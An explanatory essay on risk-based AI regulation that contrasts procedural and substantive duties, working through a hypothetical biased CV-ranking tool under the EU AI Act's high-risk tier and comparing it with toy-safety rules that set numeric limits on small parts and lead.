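# High-risk labels and what they require: procedural and substantive duties in AI regulation

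## Risk labels, procedural duties and substantive duties

Risk-based regulation sorts activities into classes by the harm they could cause, and attaches heavier duties to the classes that lawmakers consider more dangerous. Many recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) take this form; the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best known. These laws label some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The high-risk label covers uses that could cause serious harm, and it brings extra duties for the firms that make or use the system.

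Lawmakers who sort AI uses by risk decide separately which uses belong in which class and what firms must do once a use is there. A law can put every hiring tool in its top class and then require only that the maker keep a risk assessment on file. It can also regulate a use strictly without labelling it, as a general ban on discrimination does when it covers both software and human recruiters. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, read the AI Act's duties on organisations that use high-risk systems as mostly duties of care. On this reading, such an organisation guarantees that it has a monitoring system, but not that nobody will come to harm.

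### Could a firm comply and still cause the harm?

A procedural duty is a duty to carry out or document a process, such as assessing risks, keeping records, training staff, commissioning an audit or notifying people. A substantive duty requires the product or the decision itself to meet a limit or avoid a result. A duty is procedural if a firm could comply with it in full and still cause the harm that lawmakers meant to prevent.

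In a hypothetical example, a software firm trains a model on records of past employees to rank job applicants, and sells it to a supermarket chain. AI laws usually call the firm the provider and the chain the deployer. The chain receives applications from 500 women and 500 men and interviews the 100 ranked highest, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women. The selection rate is 14% for men and 6% for women, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.43. The women were just as capable as the men. The gap arose because the model learned to predict the scores managers give in performance reviews, and the managers had marked women down.

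If the law requires a documented assessment of the risk of bias, the provider can record the impact ratio of 0.43, judge it acceptable, sign the form and sell the tool. The provider has then complied, but the women still don't get the interviews. A law requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.8 would make the same tool illegal, because with these applicants at least 45 of the 100 interviews would have to go to women.

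The test works only for a named harm, because a limit is substantive only about what it measures. A tool that meets the 0.8 limit for women might still rank disabled applicants at the bottom, or pick the wrong women.

Substantive duties can also become less strict in practice. European data protection law and British financial regulation, as Reed and colleagues describe them, both require firms to achieve set outcomes, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument. However, regulators tend to be lenient with firms that followed their published guidance, and they find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure when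 the firm had sensible controls. Reed and colleagues consider the remaining duty closer to due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

### Five kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. A firm plans, then acts, then produces outputs, some of which are harms to other people. A prescribed design, which they call technology-based regulation, governs the acting stage by naming the equipment or the steps. A performance standard governs the output by setting a measurable result and leaving the method to the firm. A management-based rule governs the planning by making firms analyse their own risks, write a plan and, in most versions, follow it. The usual list also includes disclosure and outcome liability. Each of these approaches would require something different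 of the ranking tool.

| Kind of rule | What it would demand of the ranking tool | Could the firm comply while the gap remains? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | Remove names, photographs and sex from the inputs | Yes; career breaks or hobbies can carry the same information |
| Performance standard | Show an impact ratio of at least 0.8 among real applicants | No, for the groups that the standard covers |
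| Management-based rule | Analyse how the ranking could disadvantage a group, write a plan, follow it, keep records | Yes, if the plan tolerates the gap |
| Disclosure | Tell applicants that software ranks them, or publish the selection rates | Yes |
| Outcome liability | Nothing beforehand; compensate applicants whom the tool wrongs | The gap itself creates the debt, if someone can prove the wrong |

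A rule that prescribes a product's design is hard to classify as procedural or substantive. Unlike a paperwork requirement, it constrains the product itself, but it prevents harm only if the regulator picked the right feature. Disclosure is also hard to classify. Coglianese and Lazer treat it as a goal in its own right when it is meant to inform the public, and as an elementary management-based rule when it is meant to make managers notice what their firm is doing, since planning starts with gathering information.

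### Why lawmakers choose procedure

The main argument is that a regulator must know which design works to prescribe one, and must be able to measure results cheaply to set a performance standard. Coglianese and Lazer build their analysis on these two conditions. A prescribed design is workable where firms are similar and their technology is stable, and a performance standard is workable where the regulator can measure harm or a good proxy for it. Management-based rules are most useful when neither condition holds, because the firm then knows far more than the regulator about where things can go wrong. Even in fruit juice, a less varied industry than many, no two processors use the same ingredients, techniques and buildings, according to the US Food and Drug Administration.

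Hiring software only partly matches this description. Employers and jobs vary so much that a prescribed design would fit badly, but it is easy to count who gets an interview. It is hard to measure whether the ranking was right, since nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed. Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning therefore supports relying on procedure alone less strongly for the gap in interviews than for the quality of the ranking, and a law could sensibly treat the two differently.

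*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the law professor Andrew Selbst, applies the argument from knowledge to AI. In an algorithmic impact assessment, a developer studies a system's possible harms and documents the study before putting the system to use. These assessments are modeled on the environmental impact statement, which United States law has required for federal projects since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Selbst gives them two goals, which are to make developers think about harm early, while changes are still easy to make, and to leave a record of what the developers decided and why.

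The hiring tool shows why the record matters. Someone chose the training data and chose to predict review scores rather than sales or length of service, which would each have produced a different list. An applicant who sues needs to know whether the firm tested alternatives, what they would have cost and why it rejected them, because in practice courts want to know whether the employer was at fault. Selbst points out that without a legal duty, firms have no regulatory reason to run those tests or write down the answers. On this view, procedural duties make a later substantive remedy possible, but Selbst does not think they are enough. He calls assessments a second-best approach that could supply the knowledge for more concrete rules, and concedes that reformers may get only one chance to legislate, in which case a stopgap would be a mistake.

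A duty to analyse risks may also prompt firms to reduce them. Firms overlook improvements that would pay for themselves because looking for them costs money, so requiring firms to look can change what they do even if the law requires nothing more. Massachusetts has a toxics law that works almost exactly this way. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through the plant and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. The plan stays confidential, and the firm need not carry it out. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities nevertheless reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state reported a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions, and claimed part of the credit for its law. The law's contribution is unclear, because many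 other New England states with no comparable programme also cut their emissions faster than the national average. The 80% figure is better evidence, though it relies on firms' own reports and counts trivial projects the same as large ones.

### Why procedure can leave the harm where it was

Critics point out that a firm under a purely procedural duty sets its own limit. The provider of the ranking tool decides what counts as a risk, how large a gap is tolerable and when the residual risk (what remains after safety measures) is small enough to ignore. Selbst expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to shape those decisions. He predicts that assessments will improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. He is more optimistic about the record-keeping goal, because regulators learn something even from documents that firms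 produce reluctantly.

Documents can also take the place of results. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, which lead organisations to recast their work in a form that an auditor can examine. Power argued that audits struggle to deliver the assurance people expect and bring their own values into the organisation, with unintended side effects. Auditing has kept growing despite criticism from academics and practitioners. His later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, looks to the audit trail for an explanation. Leaving a trail produces accounts that an auditor can check, and it also forms the habits of the people who leave it. Sociologists of employment law call one product of this process symbolic compliance, meaning policies and offices that signal obedience without changing what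 the law was meant to change.

Procedural duties can still reduce harm, but only if the firm looks for the problem, finds it, acts on it, and is checked by someone able to tell whether it did. If any of these steps fails, the firm can complete all its paperwork without reducing the harm.

A firm's search for risks fails when it looks only where it is convenient. The provider may test for a gap between men and women but never test for disability, or test on data pooled from all its customers when the gap appears only at the supermarket. Coglianese and Lazer also see a motive for leaving hazards out, since a firm gains little by listing one that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, particularly if it is expensive to fix. These are often the hazards that the law relies on the firm's expertise to find.

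Firms fail to find risks partly because knowledge is scattered. The provider knows how it trained the model but not who applies to the supermarket, while the supermarket knows its applicants but not how the model was trained. Firms may also not want to find risks. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while a firm that monitors closely produces evidence against itself. They add that when the law specifies the required processes in detail, a regulator can confirm that a test took place without judging whether it was any good.

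Coglianese and Lazer offer a small model of when a firm moves from finding a problem to acting on it. Planning costs the firm Cp. Carrying out the plan brings a net payoff M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only by planning, so beforehand it must rely on the expected value, E(M). Without a law, the firm plans if E(M) − Cp > 0 and carries out the plan if M > 0. A regulator can add an expected penalty P1 for not planning and another, P2, for planning but not carrying out the plan. If planning looks unprofitable but carrying out the plan would be profitable (E(M) − Cp < 0, M > 0), P1 is enough, and the Massachusetts law relies on this case. If both planning and carrying out the plan are unprofitable, the regulator needs both penalties. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation.

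Their worked example shows that requiring firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and otherwise expects nothing. The expected benefit, E(M), is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If the regulator makes firms carry out what they find, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a repair that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not look. A legislature that enforces action must therefore also enforce honest planning, which is much harder to verify.

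For the ranking tool, much depends on whether M is positive or negative. A model that discards capable women is worse at its job, so some repairs should be profitable. But the supermarket never meets the people it turned away, so it may not notice the improvement. If it doesn't, the provider bears the cost of the repair without gaining any sales.

Procedural regimes economise on checking, and the early record of American fish processing shows the result. Since the late 1990s, processors have had to identify hazards in their own production, set their own control limits and keep records. Inspectors came about once a year and looked at a single product line. Coglianese and Lazer report that this line was not running in about half of the visits, so the inspectors could review only paperwork. After three years, most processors still had plans that broke the regulator's rules. Lawmakers can add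 checks by private auditors, but an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and the regulator must then watch the auditor as well as the firm.

### Three questions for any regime

These weak points suggest three questions to ask of a law that claims to control a high risk: who sets the limit on harm, who checks, and what happens when the result is bad. The questions apply to medical devices and meat plants as much as to software, and regulators in older fields have had decades to answer them.

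Under a purely management-based rule, the provider of the ranking tool sets the limit and pays an auditor to check compliance, and a firm whose tool keeps women from interviews faces no consequences if its paperwork is in order. Under a performance standard of 0.8, the legislature sets the limit, a regulator checks the tool against the supermarket's own figures, and a tool that fails is withdrawn. Most actual regimes combine elements of both, and practice often differs from the statute.

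## The EU AI Act's high-risk tier

The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as a single set of rules for AI systems sold or used in its member states. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices and leaves most AI systems with few duties or none. Most of its detailed duties apply to the high-risk tier in between, which concerns harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the hypothetical ranking tool, which selected 70 men and 30 women for interview, would fall in this tier.

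None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, and some papers from 2026 still give those dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. For now, how they will work can only be inferred from the Act's text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

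### Does the label apply?

Article 6 classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under EU laws on goods such as medical devices, if those laws require an outside body to check the product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas including education, credit, policing and employment. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

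Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because somebody could ask it to rank CVs. But if the supermarket turned one into its CV-ranking tool, Article 25 would treat the supermarket as the provider, because it had changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. The supermarket would then have all the provider's duties, which few supermarkets could meet for a model that another firm trained.

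Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve on work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The ranking tool does not qualify, even if its provider argues that it only prepares a choice that a manager makes, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions of performance at work.

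The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to authorities on request. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed two entries from the form, including the short summary of the provider's grounds. The public will therefore see which condition a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

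### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system. Some of them have the form of a limit, though none contains a figure.

| Article | What the ranking tool's provider must do | Does it set a limit on harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, leave only "acceptable" risk | Yes, without a figure; the provider judges first |
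| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for bias and mitigate it | On the data, not on who gets an interview |
| 11, technical documentation | Describe the system and show that it complies | No |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | No; it prescribes a design feature |
| 13, transparency | Give the supermarket instructions that include accuracy and known risks | No; it is disclosure |
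| 14, human oversight | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | No; it prescribes a design feature |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare the accuracy | Yes, without a figure; the provider judges first |

Article 10 comes closest to addressing what went wrong in the ranking tool. The provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those it finds. It must also address its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The tool's fault is its assumption that managers' review scores measure good work. A provider that did all this honestly would have a good chance of finding the problem.

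The requirements in Article 10, however, apply to the data sets, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The supermarket's records could represent its past staff perfectly, without a single typing mistake, and still contain the managers' bias. The text leaves open whether an unfair score is an "error". If an authority or court decided that it is, the article would become much more demanding.

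Article 15 may do even less for the rejected women. The provider chooses how to measure accuracy, tests the tool and declares the result in the instructions. The ranking tool could look excellent when measured against review scores because it has learned to predict lower scores for women. Article 13 would require the provider to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The human overseer required by Article 14 can reject any recommendation, but a recruiter who reads the top 100 applications has little reason to open the 101st and cannot tell from any single CV that a group is missing.

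### Who decides what is acceptable?

Article 9(5) requires measures that leave a residual risk which "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system and assesses its own compliance. An authority may later disagree, and a court may overrule the authority.

The surrounding text supports both a strict and a lenient reading. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". On a strict reading, the provider would have to build a model that predicted length of service if doing so would shrink the gap between women and men, even if customers liked it less. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate, and it refers to "an appropriate balance" among measures. A provider could argue from those words that a costly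 redesign was unnecessary. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but the provider chooses the thresholds itself, so long as they are "appropriate" to the purpose. It could choose an impact ratio of 0.4, and the tool, at 0.43, would pass.

Legal scholars disagree about how much such words require. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino considered an earlier draft's requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" unworkable. They preferred a test of reasonableness that draws on negligence law and medical device regulation, under which a firm weighs the harm against the cost of preventing it. A provider that could have prevented the harm cheaply and didn't would have acted unreasonably, however good its paperwork. They also wanted regulators to give detailed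 guidance and affected people to have a say, because the judgement involves values as well as engineering.

Sandra Wachter is far less hopeful in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), arguing that lobbying by technology companies and member states left the Act too dependent on self-regulation and self-certification, with weak oversight. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, in *The EU AI Act* (2025), see a tension in the Act's use of product safety law to protect fundamental rights. The idea of residual risk illustrates the problem. People accept that a power saw will remain somewhat dangerous, but it is much harder to say what rate of sex discrimination is acceptable, because each woman has her own right not to suffer it, and a low average rate does not justify violating that right.

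An open-ended word can set a real limit, as the reasonableness argument holds and negligence law has long shown. But in negligence law, judges give "reasonable" its content by deciding, in case after case brought by injured people, what a careful person would have done. The AI Act gives the rejected applicant no claim for damages, so authorities and standards bodies will have to define "acceptable". If neither does, Article 9(5) will impose only a procedural duty in practice, despite its substantive wording. Wachter's criticism is therefore stronger on who applies the test than on how the test is worded.

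Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite objection, that the tier demands too much. The Act's text partly supports this view. A provider must keep documents available for ten years and must aim for data that are complete and free of errors, which large data sets never are. It must also commit to thresholds without knowing whether an authority will agree with them. Raposo's objection is compatible with Wachter's, because a vague duty can lead a cautious firm to spend heavily on documenting everything in case an authority asks, while a careless firm can judge its risks acceptable and spend almost nothing.

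The 2026 amendment mostly addressed the complaint about burden. Small and mid-sized firms may now use a simplified form for technical documentation, and small firms without corporate partners may run a simpler quality management system. The amendment also removed the required outcome from Article 4, which covers all AI systems. Firms previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level.

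In Article 5, lawmakers set limits themselves. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and a risk assessment cannot make it lawful. If the ranking tool's provider added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces, it would probably break this ban, however well it documented the feature. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

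Even the bans require judgement. The ban on manipulative systems depends on "significant harm". A provider whose general image generator could foreseeably produce the images forbidden by the ninth ban does not breach that ban if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent them. Still, the text states the prohibited result, so the dispute is about whether the safeguards prevent it, and nobody has to decide first how much of it is acceptable.

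### Counting the requirements

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) tried to count how much of Articles 9 to 15 is about the dangers of AI and how much is about paperwork. They split the articles at each numbered point and each "shall", "must" or "may", which produced 111 candidate requirements. They then removed permissions, duties on bodies such as the Commission, sentences that only introduce a list, and Article 8, which adds no duty of its own, leaving 87 requirements.

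Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 requirements into three classes, weighting each vote by the rater's confidence. They found 27 that address an AI-specific risk source, such as biased training data or people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Another 40 require a process and 20 require documentation. The raters classed all 18 requirements in Article 9 as process and 14 of the 16 in Article 13 as documentation. The requirements about risk sources are mostly in Article 10 (11 of 19), Article 14 (8 of 12) and Article 15 (6 of 8).

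The raters agreed fairly well, scoring 0.69 overall on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was weakest, at 0.61, on which requirements address a risk source, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46. The raters all belonged to the same institution, and the study leaves the use of raters with legal expertise to future work. All eight authors list Siemens as an employer, and the company has a commercial interest in how the Act treats its products. That is a reason to replicate the study, and the rules for splitting the text are explicit enough for anyone to repeat that first step.

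The count by Schnitzer and colleagues also uses the 2024 text. Three of the 40 separate risk sources they list come from Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a, which is outside the articles they counted.

The raters sorted requirements by subject, not by what a firm must achieve, so the 27 and 60 requirements do not correspond to substantive and procedural duties. The two Article 13 requirements in the risk-source class are duties to disclose, and a provider can disclose a danger without reducing it. The duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible is among Article 9's 18 process requirements, although it may be the most demanding duty in the tier. The count also gives every requirement the same weight, so the duty to print the provider's contact details counts as much as the duty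 to be accurate.

The Act names some risks but leaves providers to identify most of them. Schnitzer and colleagues note that it does not explicitly address distribution shift, which occurs when the people a system is used on differ from those in its training data. A hiring tool trained on one supermarket's employees and sold to another would have this problem.

### Self-assessment and the late standards

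Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the requirements. For every Annex III use except biometrics, such as facial recognition, Article 43 prescribes internal control. The ranking tool's provider examines its own quality management system and documentation, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, as makers of many ordinary goods do themselves. No notified body, or outside assessor, takes part. Notified bodies have failed badly elsewhere, most notoriously over breast implants, but they at least provide a second review of the documentation.

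After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities check it. If a company built the ranking tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office in Brussels would supervise the tool instead. The Omnibus gave that office explicit powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties.

Harmonised standards are supposed to define words like "appropriate" for providers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee that experts from industry, academia and civil society can join via their national standards bodies. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proving non-compliance to public authorities. If the committee wrote an accuracy level or a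 bias threshold into a standard, it would in effect set the Act's limit.

Political control over that step is modest, and lawmakers do not vote on the content of the standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked how the European Commission reviews AI standards and whether the process is transparent and inclusive. The Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard and publishes a reference to it only if the assessment is positive.

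The standards are late. The European Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the later one of August 2025. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, had assumed that the high-risk rules would begin two or three years after August 2024. The Omnibus gives the lack of standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing those rules.

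CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission had published the reference. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, in any sector. Such a standard governs the firm, and can require a written procedure for setting accuracy targets without setting a target. The earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), accordingly opens its definitions with management-system terms.

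It is unclear whether the presumption covers the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40(1) applies the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but this duty is in Article 17, which is in Section 3. The Omnibus added a paragraph that mentions both sections but left the older sentence unchanged.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Union explains that whether a system was already on the market depends on when the first unit of its type and model went on sale. A provider that launches the ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting any of Articles 9 to 15. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply, in August 2030. Software changes often,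 so the exemption may expire quickly for actively developed products. But it gives providers a reason not to redesign a biased model.

### Would a numeric limit help?

Statistical certification is one proposal for giving "acceptable" a fixed meaning. A public authority would set a maximum failure rate, and the provider would have to show by random testing that the system's true rate is below it. A provider that tests *n* randomly chosen cases without a failure can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* if (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. That takes 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

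This works well where anybody can recognise a failure, such as a camera missing a pedestrian, but less well in hiring, where wrong rejections stay hidden. The authority could instead set a minimum impact ratio, say 0.8, and require the provider to prove that the tool meets it. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample of the people who will apply, a standard approximation shows how much the provider can prove from that sample.

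The sample is large enough to show that the tool falls short of a ratio of 0.8. Its observed ratio is 0.43, and the true ratio is unlikely to be above about 0.6 after allowing for chance. But the sample is too small to show that even a perfectly even tool meets the threshold. If 50 women and 50 men had got interviews, a true ratio as low as 0.73 would still be compatible with the result at the 95% level. With one applicant in ten getting an interview, the provider would need about 980 applicants of each sex to rule out a ratio below 0.8 if the observed ratio were 1, and about 3,500 of each if it were 0.9.

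A large supermarket chain can supply those numbers, but a small employer cannot, and most employers cannot supply them for disabled applicants. The provider could pool data from all its customers, but this would hide a gap that exists at only one of them. The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the figure. Many fair tools will fail for lack of data if the provider must prove fairness, and many unfair ones will pass if the authority must prove unfairness. Any certificate would also stop being meaningful once the mix of applicants changed.

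Setting a number would still improve on the present text, because providers could no longer choose their own. The Commission could do this under Article 41, which lets it write common specifications for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 if standards are late or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no published standard covers the requirement or will do so soon. A provider that departed from a specification would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent. The harder part is political, since somebody would have to defend 0.8 rather than 0.7 or 0.9 in public, whereas under Article 9 the provider makes that choice in a file that few people will read.

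### What the supermarket must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers. The supermarket must use the tool according to its instructions and assign competent people with the authority to overrule it. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used on them. Reed and colleagues read these as duties of care, which fits, because they require the supermarket to act sensibly but don't require its interviews to be fair.

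The supermarket must also stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk. A count of 70 men and 30 women should be reason enough. But the supermarket has to monitor the tool only "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider wrote. If the instructions don't mention counting interviews by sex, the supermarket may never count them. The new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect bias, but expressly doesn't require them to look for it.

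Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it does not cover the supermarket. A public hospital that bought the same ranking tool would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it would do if the harm occurred, then send the results to the authority. Article 27 does not require the hospital to give up the tool if the assessment comes out badly.

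### When the result is bad

Suppose the gap is discovered in 2028, in a version of the tool that falls under the Act. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the supermarket for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. She may learn that software ranked her 412th on predicted performance. Because the right concerns her own case, she won't necessarily learn that the software ranked women lower in general, so the explanation is useful mainly as a reason to ask more questions.

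She can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act gives her no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Her claim would rest on ordinary equality law, which requires employers to justify neutral-looking practices that put women at a particular disadvantage.

The Act's documentation requirements could help with such a case. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a provider's documentation, which since the amendment they request through the market surveillance authority. If the file shows that the provider knew the ratio was 0.43 and judged it acceptable, the file becomes evidence. Selbst had this use of records in mind. The applicant herself, however, has no right to see the file.

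The authority can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties. The same ceiling applies to the supermarket under Article 26. For breaking an Article 5 ban, the ceiling is €35 million or 7%. For small firms the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to mid-sized firms, except for breaches of the bans. Fines go to public funds. A provider can be fined only for breaching the Act, so it would owe nothing if it had followed every article and an authority could not show that the residual risk was unacceptable.

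Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the provider or another responsible firm to remove the risk. A provider with good paperwork can therefore still have to change its product. EU market surveillance law defines a product that presents a risk as one whose potential for harm goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable". Article 9(5) also uses the word "acceptable", but there the provider applies it, whereas under Article 82 a public authority does.

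This is the closest the high-risk tier comes to controlling the result, and it has limits. The duty can get the ranking tool corrected, but it does nothing for the women the tool has already turned away. The authority must also discover the gap, either by inspecting the tool or through a complaint, a report from the supermarket, or the provider's report of a serious incident, a term that covers breaches of fundamental rights law. It must then persuade the Commission, which reviews the measure, that intervention was justified, even though there is no agreed figure to cite. This work requires staff who can test a model, and some member states had still not set up their national authorities when the EU postponed the rules.

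## Product safety rules with measurable limits

The EU took many of the mechanisms in the AI Act's high-risk tier, including the CE mark, self-assessment and harmonised standards, from its rules for ordinary goods such as toys and toasters. For toys, however, lawmakers and standards bodies have turned most of the open-ended requirements into numerical limits and laboratory tests.

### How a toy gets its CE mark

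Suppose a company makes a stuffed bear with plastic eyes for one-year-olds. The European Union's Toy Safety Directive of 2009 governs the bear for now. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which is stricter but has the same basic structure, will replace the directive on 1 August 2030.

Both laws start with a broad requirement. Under Article 5 of the new regulation, a toy must not present a risk to health or safety when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". An annex adds specific requirements, such as that detachable parts of toys for children under three must have "such dimensions as to prevent them being swallowed or inhaled".

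Those dimensions are in CEN's EN 71 series, not in the annex. CEN is one of the two bodies now writing the AI standards. Makers need not follow EN 71, but a toy that meets it gets the presumption of conformity that the AI Act also uses. The testing company SGS explains in *EN 71 toy standards to be revised in 2025* (2025) that following a newer edition doesn't give a maker this presumption until the Commission has published a reference to that edition.

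The maker may certify the bear itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, Article 26 requires a notified body to examine a sample. The AI Act is more lenient, because the ranking tool's provider may assess its own tool even if no standard covers it.

Many of the remaining duties are procedural. The maker analyses the bear's hazards, compiles a technical file, keeps it for ten years and affixes the mark. The maker also decides how many bears to test, according to European Commission guidance on plush toys, but it does not decide what counts as a pass.

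### Limits for small parts and lead

EN 71-1 addresses choking by testing whether the toy breaks. For a toy like the bear, SGS's *International safety standards reference guide for toys & premiums* (2026) lists test conditions that include five drops from 0.85 metres, a twist of 0.34 newton-metres and a pull of 90 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kg. The pull is 50 newtons for parts no bigger than 6 mm.

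If an eye comes off a toy bear, the tester puts it into a small cylinder modelled on a child's mouth, according to *Info & recommendations about toys* from the Austrian health agency AGES. The bear fails if the eye fits completely inside, in any orientation and without squeezing, according to Centexbel, a Belgian testing institute. The cylinder is about 32 mm wide and 57 mm deep at its deepest point. Canada's *Toys Regulations* (2011) include nearly identical dimensions, while the EU leaves them to the standard EN 71.

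For metals, EU lawmakers set the limits themselves, and the standard EN 71-3 describes the test. A laboratory soaks a sample of the toy in dilute hydrochloric acid at body temperature, to imitate a child's stomach, and measures how much metal dissolves. The limit for lead is 2.0 mg per kilogram of dry or powdery material such as chalk, 0.5 mg for liquid or sticky material such as finger paint, and 23 mg for material that a child would have to scrape off, such as a toy bear's eyes. For cadmium, the limits are 1.3, 0.3 and 17 mg.

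The limits on lead in toys are based on an estimate of harm. The European Food Safety Authority linked a daily dose of 0.5 micrograms of lead per kilogram of body weight to effects on the developing brain. For a child weighing 7.5 kg, that is 3.75 micrograms a day. Toys are allowed to contribute only 5% of this, or 0.19 micrograms, because children also take in lead from food and dust. Regulators assume that a child might swallow 100 mg of chalky material, 400 mg of liquid or 8 mg of scrapings in a day. If 100 mg of chalky material may release 0.19 micrograms, a kilogram may release 1.9 mg, which rounds to 2.0 mg. The same calculation gives limits of 0.5 mg per kilogram for liquids and 23 mg per kilogram for scrapings.

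Every step of that calculation involves a judgement, and regulators have changed their minds. The 2009 Directive originally allowed 13.5 mg of lead in dry material, almost seven times the present limit. The main US toy standard still allows 90 mg in most materials. But these arguments take place before the bear goes on sale, and not only among people who sell bears. The maker of a bear whose eyes release 40 mg cannot judge the remaining risk acceptable and sign the form.

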